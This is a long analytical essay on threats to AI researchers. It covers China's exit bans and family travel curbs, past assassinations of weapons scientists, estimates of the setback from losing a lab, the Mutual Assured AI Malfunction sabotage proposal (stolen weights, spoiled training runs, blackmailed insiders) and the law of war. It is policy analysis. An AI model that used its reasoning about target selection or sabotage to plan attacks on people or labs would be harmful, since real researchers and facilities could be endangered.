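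On 16 October, a month after the regulation took effect, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights, unpublished source code or architecture of models that meet certain thresholds, including a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Article 4 applies to people who break export rules, so a longer list could lead to more violations and more grounds for exit bans. This is an inference from the two texts, and the draft may change.

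Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether even a conversation with someone abroad could count as transferring controlled technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology and published research. A researcher could therefore probably present a published paper in Vancouver without difficulty, but answering a question afterwards about an unreleased model would be riskier. On 20 November the law firm Akin still considered the scope of the controls unsettled, although companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)).

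China may not have imposed any technology exit bans under the new rules yet. TIMEWELL (2026), a company blog, had found no reported case by 6 November. That is weak evidence, because officials can keep some bans secret even from the people they apply to.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China now also required approval for travel, even short trips, by the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work officials considered paramount to state security. The Business Times carried the report as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The report again relied on unnamed sources, who said that officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. The sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone who needed approval.

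Bloomberg reports that the families of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and state-company executives have faced similar travel limits for years, so the extension to private companies is probably what is new. HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, however, reports that Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, was shocked and said that, as far as he knew, China had never extended such restrictions to families before.

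Bloomberg reported no official reason for including families. HK01 suggests one, citing Microsoft's 2024 offer to move 1,000 leading engineers from China to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. If families matter this much, controlling their travel is an effective way to stop an executive from emigrating. An executive who goes abroad alone also has a strong reason to return.

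Keeping the executive's family in China also gives the government people to threaten if the executive does not return, although there is no report that it has made such threats. Rehman's proposal to let selected foreign scientists bring their families to the United States would not help a family that China refuses to let leave.

### What the controls are for

The reported aims are mostly to keep technology and talent in China. Concern about physical safety appears mainly in the Journal's report of early 2025, which described a fear that the United States might detain an executive. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* cites as precedent the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the technology company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. The Taipei Times attributes the comparison to the Journal,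 so Chinese officials may not have made it.

The fear was reasonable even if it was not the main motive. Meng's arrest had shown that a Chinese technology executive could be detained in a third country. A few months after the warnings, Frazier's hypothetical about impeding DeepSeek researchers' return to China would have given officials another reason to discourage such trips.

Article 2 of the September regulation covers danger abroad from war, crime, natural disasters and epidemics, but does not cover foreign governments detaining scientists. Officials must issue warnings about the listed dangers and, when necessary, dissuade people from travelling to the riskiest places, but the traveller makes the final decision. Article 4, by contrast, lets officials protect technology by forbidding someone to leave the country.

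The travel approvals also fit a fear of leaks and emigration better than a fear of arrest. A government worried mainly about arrest would restrict trips to the United States and to countries likely to make arrests at American request, but the reported approvals apply to foreign travel in general. A family holiday in a country friendly to China carries little risk of arrest, but it gives the family a chance to emigrate.

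Prior quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who told the German broadcaster DW that the recent restrictions suggest deep concern about a weak economy and money leaving the country. This concern may help explain the regulation, which covers far more than technology, but it explains less about why officials would select individual AI researchers by their importance.

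Whatever their purpose, the controls may make some researchers safer. Yahya El-Meshad and Gerald Bull were both killed in European cities, where Iraq, the country they worked for, could not protect them. A foreign intelligence service would probably find it harder to abduct or kill a Chinese researcher in Hangzhou than in Paris. But to approve travel, officials must keep some record of who needs permission, and a rival that obtained it would learn whom China considers hardest to replace.

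### The costs to China

According to Bloomberg's reports, the approvals are likely to make it harder for AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Because officials select people who are already important, the approvals may also encourage young engineers and researchers who want international careers to leave before they become important. China could keep its established experts but lose some of their potential successors.

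China was already keeping more of its graduates before the 2026 controls. HK01 quotes figures from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, showing that 69 per cent of AI researchers with a first degree from a Chinese university worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022. Carnegie attributes the rise to more jobs at home and tighter American visa rules. China still had a net loss of 1,729 top AI researchers in 2025, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. Officials had reason to worry about this loss, but good jobs were already reducing it without making researchers feel trapped.

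The damage from lost contact with foreign colleagues is harder to estimate. Chinese labs publish many of their models and methods, and their researchers can read foreign papers without leaving home. But they will miss conversations about what failed and why, and a lot of tacit knowledge spreads that way. Foreign visitors could bring some of it to China, and since October 2025 the country has offered a new visa for young scientists and engineers. In September 2026, though, the US State Department warned Americans about China's use of exit bans, which may deter some visitors.

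Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks restricting skilled workers will hurt China more than restricting money. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she told DW. The engineer could still work in China, so the loss would fall mainly on companies trying to build factories or research teams abroad.

### Protection and confinement

Officials can refuse someone a trip to protect or control them, and the two can be hard to tell apart. One difference is how much the person can decide, since someone under protection can usually find out what the danger is and decline the help. The AI researchers in Bloomberg's reports apparently can't travel without permission, and the reports mention no published criteria or way to appeal a refusal.

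Nikolai Vavilov's case shows that being valuable to the state gives a scientist little protection. He was one of the leading geneticists of his time and travelled widely, including to the United States, to study farming methods. Frazier notes that his knowledge was enormously important when famine was widespread. The Soviet government therefore had an obvious interest in letting him work, but it came to distrust him and arrested him in 1940. Once a government distrusts an expert, the expert's importance can make the supposed disloyalty seem more dangerous. The residents of the Soviet closed cities and Qian Xuesen in the United States also lost much of their freedom to governments that valued their skills.

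China treats AI researchers far less harshly than Stalin treated Vavilov. The Manus founders were reportedly free to travel again within about seven months, and Xiao still runs the company. But their case shows that a government can use its power over a researcher's movements to win a business dispute, even when the researcher has moved abroad.

Travel controls can also make researchers harder to protect. If a foreign agent approaches or threatens a researcher at a conference, Chinese security officers need to hear about it quickly. But the researcher has good reason not to tell them if the researcher or their children might lose permission to travel as a result.

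## How AI researchers differ from nuclear scientists

Chinese officials reportedly decide who needs travel approval based on how important each person is to the country. A foreign government choosing whom to attack would have to make a similar judgement, and earlier attackers often misjudged how dangerous a programme was or which people it depended on. The table compares the cases by what the attacker feared, its alternatives, the retaliation it risked and what it achieved.

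| Case | What the attacker feared | Alternatives | Risk of retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot against Heisenberg, 1942–44 | A German atomic bomb | Bombing and commando raids | Little, since total war had already begun | None |
| Peenemünde raid, 1943 | Rockets aimed at British cities | Bombing only the laboratories and factory | Little, for the same reason | A delay of two months at most |
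| Capture of German specialists, 1945–46 | That the other victor would get them | Offering them jobs | Almost none | Years of useful work |
| German engineers in Egypt, 1962–65 | Missiles with radioactive or chemical warheads | Pressure on West Germany, job offers, waiting | Low | Some departures, probably owed more to jobs |
| El-Meshad and Iraq's suppliers, 1980 (Israel suspected) | An Iraqi bomb | An air strike, which Israel carried out in 1981 | Apparently low | A short delay at most |
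| Gerald Bull, 1990 (attacker unknown) | Probably his giant gun | Bombing the gun or seizing its parts | Unclear | The project stopped, though Europe also seized parts |
| Iranian scientists, 2007–20 (Israel suspected) | An Iranian bomb | Sanctions, diplomacy, cyber sabotage | Moderate, but lower if deniable | Short-term disruption |
| Iranian scientists, 2025–26 | An Iranian bomb | Talks, or bombing only the nuclear sites | Lower after Iran's allies weakened | Probably a longer delay, hard to separate from the bombing |
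| European arms executives, 2024–26 (Russian plots alleged) | Weapons for Ukraine | Sabotage of factories and deliveries | Modest so far | No deaths, but fear and expense |
| Mikhail Shatsky, 2024 (Ukraine reportedly responsible) | Missiles already hitting Ukraine | Air defence, strikes on factories | Little beyond the existing war | No known delay |

None of these cases involved a great power at peace killing the scientists of another great power that could strike back. The alleged Russian plots come closest, because Germany is not at war with Russia and has nuclear-armed allies. But those plots failed, and they had nothing to do with a race to invent something. The American fear of a German bomb most resembles the fear that advanced AI might provoke, but it arose during a war that had already removed most reasons for restraint.

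Frazier compares AI researchers with nuclear scientists but also points out where the comparison is weak. Nuclear scientists usually work for a government, and only on weapons, while most AI researchers work for companies that sell to civilians as well as armies. He thinks this could give an attacker a different motive. Even if investors have overvalued AI start-ups, an attack on their leaders could derail military contracts and disrupt the wider economy. But a government that mainly feared a superweapon would gain little from that, and its own economy might suffer too.

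### Few people or many

Labs pay their best researchers as if a few people matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that the American government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. He lists their scarcity as one of nine constraints on the AI race, along with chip factories, electricity and money.

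But labs may pay researchers so much because the labs' models are nearly equal. A researcher who can put one company slightly ahead is worth a fortune to that company. The country gains much less, since a competing company would have given it almost as good a model anyway.

Tacit knowledge is a better reason to think that individuals matter. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) observe in *Superstar Extinction* that techniques in the life sciences often remain partly tacit long after their discovery, and that they spread within close teams. Training a large AI model is probably similar, since someone who has rescued a failing training run will know things that aren't recorded in any paper.

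Several American labs have this kind of knowledge, though. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's new model overtook one of Google's on an independent index that both companies cite. If one lab lost the people in charge, the United States could rely on another, which a country with a single nuclear weapons programme cannot do.

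Labs also lose senior people through ordinary departures. By the time Frazier wrote in July 2025, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief technology officer had each started a new AI company. OpenAI was still releasing leading models sixteen months later. Such moves also spread tacit knowledge, so an attack on one company would not destroy that knowledge. But people who resign, unlike those who are killed, can hand over their work before they leave and answer former colleagues' questions afterward.

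A lab that falls behind can also copy its rivals. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how Chinese companies "distil" American models by training their own models on those models' answers. It is unclear how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model released in 2026, came from copying rather than from its developers' ingenuity.

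### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

Azoulay and colleagues measured how an eminent scientist's death affects the research output of co-authors. They identified 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Sudden deaths make a good test because nobody could prepare for them. For each scientist, they followed an average of 47 co-authors at American medical schools and compared them with similar people whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

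The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on similar topics, but not much steeper for those who had worked with the dead scientist closely or recently. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. If they had mainly lost a skilled teammate, the closest collaborators should have suffered much more than the rest.

The 5 to 8 per cent figure covers only the dead scientists' collaborators. It leaves out the papers the scientists would have written themselves, and the rest of a field may do better. *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field* (Dengler, 2019) describes a later study in which research picked up after a leading scientist died. Outsiders published about 8 per cent more in the field, while the scientist's collaborators published much less in it. Eminent scientists may unintentionally discourage newcomers.

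A state would probably try to remove several people at once, so Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists is a closer comparison in that respect. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of German universities. Losing 10 per cent of scientific talent lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation in output, and the damage lasted. Losing 10 per cent of buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Dismissing the most eminent scientists did far more harm than dismissing others.

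Waldinger's results support the idea that people matter more than buildings, but they may not apply well to AI. A physicist in 1933 needed much less equipment than an AI researcher, who can't train a leading model without a data centre full of scarce chips. German universities also struggled to replace the scientists they had dismissed, because the government was driving similar scientists out of the country. An American lab that lost ten researchers could try to hire replacements from its competitors.

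### How far losing a lab would set a country back

A rough calculation shows how much the closeness of the labs matters. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary and fixes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Globaia, a website that charts the index, shows the best score rising from 122 in March 2023 to 174. Since April 2024, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year.

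If the best American lab is 2 points ahead of the second best and an attacker puts the leader completely out of action, the country's best model is then 2 points worse. If the second lab improves by 15 points a year, it needs 2/15 of a year, or about seven weeks, to close that gap.

The assumption favors the attacker, because killing a few researchers would leave the lab with its models, code, chips and hundreds of other staff. The country might lose much less than seven weeks.

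The index's history suggests that the estimate is roughly right. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some models probably lost the lead to a newer model from the same lab, since Globaia counts only 12 changes from one lab to another, or about one every three months.

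The result depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That implies a pace of about 24 points a year, so the second lab would need only about a month to make up 2 points. The figures also suggest that a country that lost all its closed labs could fall back on models about four months behind. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, and the country would still need researchers to build the next model.

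The calculation could also underestimate the loss, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test. If the leading lab had an unreleased model that put it 8 points ahead, losing the lab would set the country back about 28 weeks at the slower pace.

A lasting slowdown would add to the delay. If losing leading researchers slowed the whole country's progress by 8 per cent, the top of the range Azoulay and colleagues found among co-authors, the country would fall about four weeks further behind every year. This estimate is a big extrapolation from medical research, but the seven-week figure does not include any lasting slowdown.

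Fear could do more damage than the deaths. Frazier imagines an attack on a few AI experts at a party in the San Francisco area. Afterwards, some of their colleagues might hesitate to go to work, leave the field or move to a country that protects them better. The fear would affect every lab at once, so the second-best lab could not carry on as before. The Institute for Science and International Security expects fear to slow the recovery of Iran's nuclear program too.

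The need for repeated attacks would also weaken the case for targeting researchers. A country with three strong labs can recover quickly from losing one, but an attacker who could disable one might try to disable the others. Nobody could mistake such a campaign for a series of accidents, and the target country would be able to retaliate.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems have started to do some of the research. Anthropic says that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the company has an interest in the result. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total.

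Automation should make most researchers less valuable as targets. A lab that lost staff could run more copies of its AI systems if it had enough chips. The systems also leave records of what they tried and what failed, so less of the lab's knowledge would exist only in people's heads.

The few people who still direct the research might matter more, though. Suppose 1,000 people do a lab's research and AI systems take over the work of 900 of them. Losing ten people would once have removed 1 per cent of the lab's researchers, but it could now remove 10 per cent of those who choose what the systems work on and check the results. The lab could still call back some of the other 900, who know how it works. The remaining 100 would become very hard to replace only after the others had lost their skills and the lab had stopped training newcomers.

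Automation could make killing or abducting researchers less attractive to an attacker and coercing them more attractive. A kidnapper would gain less from one researcher's skill if AI systems could do most of the same work. But an insider with access to those systems could copy them for a rival or secretly damage them, so a foreign government would have more reason to blackmail that person.

If AI systems help build better AI systems, the race could become more frightening, because a lead of a few months might grow quickly and the government that was behind might feel it had little time to act. That government's most obvious target would then be the data centres where the systems run.

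### Other ways to slow a rival

Jordan and Whitlark's Georgia Tech article notes that states that attack scientists often use sanctions, diplomacy, cyberattacks or military force against the same programme. The United States probably gains more from restricting a rival's access to chips than it would from killing the rival's AI researchers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model, could get only 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years. In April 2026 Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead at about seven months and attributed it to roughly ten times as much computing power. Transformer supports export controls, but Liang's remarks are good evidence that a lack of chips holds his company back more than a lack of talent.

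China can't cut off American labs' chips as easily as the United States can cut off China's. Ferguson thinks China's most obvious pre-emptive move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He argues that China might not need to invade, because it could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. The move would be extremely dangerous, but unlike killing American researchers, it would give China the chips it lacks.

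Spying and recruitment are much less dangerous, but China's travel approval rules and American suspicion of Chinese employees make recruitment harder. If both governments stop researchers from moving, they close off one peaceful way to weaken a rival.

Cyberattacks are deniable, which is also the main attraction of assassination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that training runs are so unpredictable that a lab might not realise someone had sabotaged one. A researcher's death is much harder to overlook and would anger the public far more than a disappointing model would.

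A government that has cyber weapons may still attack people. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, came to light in 2010, the same year that attackers killed two Iranian nuclear scientists. Many people suspect Israel of involvement in both the worm and the killings.

Bombing a data centre could destroy more of a rival's capability than killing researchers, but it would be an open attack on the rival's territory. The damage might also be temporary. German universities recovered from the bombing that Waldinger studied, and a rich country would rebuild its data centres, though replacing the chips could take a long time while they are scarce.

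### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Wang propose using the threat of preventive sabotage to keep the peace. They argue that a superintelligent AI in one country's hands would threaten every other country's survival, whether its makers kept control of it or lost it. Other states would therefore sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce one. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking a monopoly.

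They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Their example of how a conflict might escalate has five levels:

1. Spying on a lab's communications, its staff's devices and its buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or spoiling training runs.
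3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal's list does not include killing researchers, but it does include actions that would harm people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect saboteurs to use "well-placed or blackmailed insiders", so coercion appears two levels below any physical attack on a building. They also suggest collecting information on what labs' scientists do at work, which would help anyone choosing a person to blackmail or kill. But they want data centres built far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

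Researchers may be safer because data centres are vulnerable, since an attacker who can easily disable a data centre has less reason to look for the people who work on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. If governments buried their data centres or scattered them widely, researchers living in ordinary cities might become the easier target. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres, because they fear that fortification would upset the standoff.

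Some specialists in nuclear policy dispute the claim that losing the AI race would threaten a great power's survival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons would still limit what the leading country could do. To dominate another nuclear power, a state would have to be almost certain of finding all of that power's nuclear weapons at once, and a single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but have little ability to coerce it.

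Winter-Levy mentions Hendrycks as someone who writes about AI bringing complete dominance. The argument he makes with Lalwani weakens the case for the sabotage proposal, although they do not discuss it. If a nuclear power could survive losing the race, sabotage would be a dangerous response to an exaggerated fear.

Governments would also have trouble knowing when to act. Winter-Levy warns that other countries might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at using AI to analyse intelligence. A rival could therefore act too late, or attack a harmless project that it wrongly believed was cover for a secret one. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to reduce this danger, and suggest that AI systems might eventually carry them out and report only whether a site was following the rules.

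Ferguson would rather have the two countries negotiate limits on AI, as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that such a treaty would fail without verification and a threat of force. That threat has a drawback, because a government preparing to sabotage a rival would start gathering information on the rival's staff long before it decided to attack anything.

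### If one side expected to lose

The United States has twice refrained from using force to keep a nuclear advantage. It did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the atomic bomb, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not. Winter-Levy attributes the decision not to attack the Soviet Union partly to American leaders believing the public would not tolerate it and being reluctant to start another war. The superpowers also left each other's scientists alone. But the United States was ahead both times and could wait, whereas the side that was behind in an AI race would have more reason to panic.

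China is more likely than the United States to be in that position. Ferguson considers China's insecurity rational and thinks it might be tempted to act first, because President Xi could reasonably believe that the United States will attack before China finishes building up its forces.

Killing American researchers would be a poor way for China to catch up. If the American lead is about seven months, destroying the best American lab would reduce it by less than a quarter. To close the gap, China would have to disable several labs at nearly the same time, attacking a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A government that weighed the risks carefully would probably look for another way to protect itself.

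A government that was desperate in Tobey's sense might settle for a delay of even a few weeks. During the Second World War, the United States was ready to kill Heisenberg over a danger that no longer existed. Winter-Levy offers some hope, arguing that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess what losing an AI race would mean. That should make them cautious, unless AI starts to improve so fast that they believe they have only weeks to act, or the two countries are already at war over something else.

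## Law and protection for AI researchers

A government that killed a foreign AI researcher in peacetime would break both international law and the law of the country where the killing happened. In a war, whether the killing is legal depends on what the researcher was working on, and lawyers disagree most about weapons scientists. Since the law has rarely stopped a determined attacker, Frazier and Rehman also want the American government to consider physical protection for researchers.

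### Killing in peacetime

Killing a researcher is ordinary murder under a country's criminal law, even if a foreign government ordered it. A German court blamed the Russian state for the 2019 shooting in Berlin but still gave the gunman a life sentence. A state that sends a killer also violates the other country's sovereignty. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members from using force against "the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state.

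W. Hays Parks, a senior international lawyer for the US Army, set out the American view in the Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989). He wrote that in peacetime, private citizens and public figures are entitled to immunity from deliberate violence by another country's agents. The memorandum is a legal opinion, not a statement of policy, but lawyers at the State Department, the CIA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department agreed with it.

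Parks allowed a broad exception for self-defence. He thought a state could use force against an attack, an imminent attack or a "continuing threat", which is how he justified the American air strikes on Libya in 1986. His other examples include campaigns against pirates, bandits and guerrillas. The targets in all these cases had already used violence, which a lab training a general model has not. But Parks let the government using force decide who was a threat. A government that believed a rival's AI would soon endanger its survival could claim self-defence, and outsiders would struggle to check the intelligence behind the claim.

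### The American ban on assassination

American officials are also specifically banned from assassination. President Gerald Ford introduced the ban in February 1976 after revelations about American operations to kill particular people, as Michael Schmitt, a law professor, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War*. Under Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333, which repeated the ban and is still in force, nobody who works for the US government or acts on its behalf may "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination".

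The order does not define "assassination." In 1989 George H. W. Bush's administration adopted a definition that covered only premeditated political murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Covert Operations That May Kill Foreigners*. One official's example was a man on a rooftop aiming a sniper's rifle at a chosen target. Parks accepted that the victim could be a private person, so secretly shooting a researcher to hold back a rival country would probably count as assassination. The ban does not mention kidnapping or blackmail, though other laws forbid them. A president could withdraw the order without Congress's approval, and it does not bind foreign governments.

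War weakens the ban further. In September 1990 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, fired the head of the US Air Force for suggesting that American forces should target Saddam Hussein personally. After the war with Iraq began four months later, the United States launched more than 250 missions against places where it thought Saddam was hiding.

### Who counts as a civilian in war

In an armed conflict, the rule of distinction requires each side to tell combatants from civilians and forbids it to attack civilians deliberately. Civilians lose this protection if they take a direct part in hostilities. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a combatant whatever their duties. Most AI researchers are civilians, so their legal protection depends on what "direct part" means.

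The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses three tests for direct participation in hostilities. *Applying the U.S. and ICRC Standards for Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Jackson, 2018) lists them as threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. Roughly, the act must do enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. These tests are hard to meet. The Reiss Center on Law and Security points out that, under the ICRC's approach, even a person who makes bombs for an armed group does not automatically count as one of its fighters.

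The United States has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's guidance, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches. The December 2016 text of the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) lists factors for military lawyers to consider together, including how much the act harms the enemy, how close it is to the fighting, its purpose, its military importance, and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. Under the manual, delivering ammunition to the front line counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, while working in a munitions factory far from the fighting generally doesn't.

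Frazier relies on both the Manual and the Parks memorandum, and misreports them. He writes that the Manual defines scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants, but the Department of Defense's list of combatants does not mention scientists. It covers members of the armed forces, militias and armed groups, civilians who rise up against an invader, and leaders who command forces. A civilian scientist who works with the army would normally have to take a direct part in hostilities before an enemy could lawfully attack them.

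Frazier also writes that Parks thought attacking key weapons scientists would break the limits on assassination, but Parks concluded the opposite about wartime. He considered the Manhattan Project's civilians so important that an enemy could lawfully have attacked them, and he took the same view of the scientists at Peenemünde. "Attack of these individuals would not constitute assassination," Parks wrote. (He dates the Peenemünde raid to September 1944, more than a year after the raid that killed Walter Thiel.) Frazier's version is closer to what Parks thought about peacetime, but the sentence Frazier quotes comes from the passage on war.

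The mistakes make the law look clearer than it is. As a rule of thumb, Parks suggested asking whether a government would excuse a civilian from military service because their ordinary job was more useful to the war. His prime example was a scientist in a key position on a vital weapons programme. The Defense Department quotes this passage in a footnote to its Manual, but the main text treats most munitions workers as protected. Lawyers could therefore cite the Manual either to justify killing a weapons scientist or to object to it. Parks admitted that experts did not agree on how much participation was enough, and that governments had usually settled the question as a matter of policy.

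In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual again and established a presumption that people are civilians (Voss 2023, *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*). This should help a researcher whose job the attacker knows little about, but it may not help much once the attacker knows exactly what the researcher does.

### Three researchers

Suppose first that a researcher works on a general model that students, companies and soldiers all use. The work is far from any fighting and resembles the general support that civilians give their country in a war, such as paying taxes. An enemy may not deliberately attack this person under either the ICRC's approach or the American one.

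The researcher could still die in a lawful attack on another target. If an army ran its operations from the lab's data centre, an enemy might reasonably treat the building as a military target, and the people inside would bear some of the risk. The law therefore protects a researcher better at home than at work. Because Israel killed the scientists in their flats in June 2025, it could not defend the attacks by pointing to the danger of working in a weapons laboratory, and would have to argue that the scientists themselves were lawful targets.

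A researcher who adapts a model for a military client is harder to classify. They would almost certainly keep their protection if they trained it before the war to sort orders for spare parts, but would probably lose it if they corrected its choice of targets every day during a battle, because the Department of Defense counts supplying information "of immediate use in combat operations" as taking a direct part in hostilities. Many jobs fall in between. An engineer in California who repairs targeting software for an army in Europe is thousands of miles from the fighting, but the repair could determine what the army hits that afternoon.

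In the American view, civilians who have permanently stopped taking part in hostilities regain their protection, so an enemy may not kill a former targeting engineer as punishment. But people who take part repeatedly do not regain it between occasions, so an engineer who repairs the software every week is still unprotected at the weekend.

The third researcher builds a weapon system, such as the software that guides an attack drone. Under the ICRC's approach, this person is probably still protected unless the work is part of a particular operation. Under the American approach, the comparison with a munitions worker supports protection, while Parks's rule of thumb supports attack if the programme is vital and the researcher is hard to replace. The argument for killing someone is therefore strongest when their knowledge is most valuable, and a government worried about losing a race would choose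 its targets on the same basis.

By Parks's reasoning, scientists developing a weapon can be lawful targets before it is ready, as the Manhattan Project's staff would have been. But he was writing about countries already at war. The argument that AI researchers may become targets is mostly about a government striking in peacetime to prevent a future advantage. Such a strike would have very little legal justification.

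Even someone who may lawfully kill an enemy in war may not do it treacherously. Schmitt defines wartime assassination as killing by betraying a confidence, such as by pretending to be a civilian, and he would include putting a price on an enemy's head. If Moe Berg had shot Heisenberg while posing as a physics student, he might well have broken this rule. However, Parks thought the law on soldiers in civilian clothes was unsettled, and noted that a British officer who killed a German general while dressed as a civilian received a decoration.

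Frazier hopes that clearer international law would make governments less likely to attack AI experts. Clearer law might protect people who work on general models, but it could just as easily confirm that people who build weapons are lawful targets. Rehman expects governments to respect researchers' civilian status less as the line between civilian and military AI fades. A state that kills in secret usually offers no legal defence, because it denies the killing.

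### Frazier's options for protection

In the most ambitious of Frazier's proposals, the government would protect AI experts much as the US Marshals Service protects witnesses. Marshals guard witnesses and their dependents around the clock, usually give them new identities and often move them. Frazier doubts that AI experts would change their names, but thinks some might agree to move, for example from a rural area to a city with a stronger police force. Settling many of them in one city would save money but make them easier to find. Joining would have to be voluntary, because the Constitution limits how far the government can restrict people's movements.

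Frazier estimates that protecting a witness costs a little more than $80,000 a year in today's money. At that price, protecting 500 researchers would cost about $40 million a year, and federal taxpayers would presumably pay. Frazier does not specify which labs or people would qualify.

The real cost would probably be much higher. A witness is fairly cheap to protect because few people can find them, while a researcher who publishes papers and speaks at conferences would need guards. Salesforce spent roughly $4 million on executive protection in 2025, which would pay for 50 people at the witness rate. A researcher who went into hiding would save the government money but lose their reputation, most of their colleagues and perhaps the work itself. This option makes most sense for a few people who face a specific threat, preferably for a short time.

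The government could instead subsidise labs that improve their own security. Everyone who worked at those labs would benefit, and taxpayers would share the cost with the companies. Frazier thinks this would raise far fewer concerns about civil liberties and might lead researchers to choose employers partly by how well they protect their staff. But the largest labs can already afford guards, so they might take public money for security they would have bought anyway. Frazier worries more about experts at poorly funded start-ups, who would gain little unless the subsidy favoured small employers.

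Researchers at subsidised labs would face more background checks and more monitoring at work. They would also lose their protection when they resigned, even if a foreign government was still interested in them. Some might therefore stay in jobs they wanted to leave.

Frazier's cheapest idea is for labs to share information with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security, at a modest cost to both the labs and the agencies. Leading staff would report planned trips abroad, worrying messages and suspicious incidents. For experts who already have bodyguards, he thinks better contact between the guards and the government might be enough.

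Sharing reports would help most with incidents that look harmless on their own. Igor D'iu allegedly followed two Palantir employees. Each might have taken him for a nuisance, but an official who heard about both incidents would have had good reason to suspect something worse.

Researchers would give up some privacy. Reporting a trip is much less of a burden than asking permission for one, but some Chinese engineers who at first only had to report their trips later had to ask permission. Frazier accepts that the idea would work only if experts trusted officials to guard their information and not use it for political ends.

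### What the American government already does

American agencies can already do some of this. An AI researcher whose life was in danger could presumably expect a warning like the one about Armin Papperger. A warning would help only if the agencies discovered the plot in time, and the researcher might still need bodyguards.

Prosecutors can also act before anyone gets hurt, as they did in D'iu's case. The Marshals might protect a researcher who agreed to testify against a blackmailer, but the reason would be the testimony, not the researcher's knowledge of AI.

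In July 2025, Frazier found no clear American strategy for protecting AI experts. It is unclear whether any government had created a programme for them by December 2026, partly because a government might keep such a programme secret. The best-documented measures elsewhere serve other purposes. Germany guards an arms manufacturer, and China restricts its researchers' travel mainly to keep their knowledge in the country.

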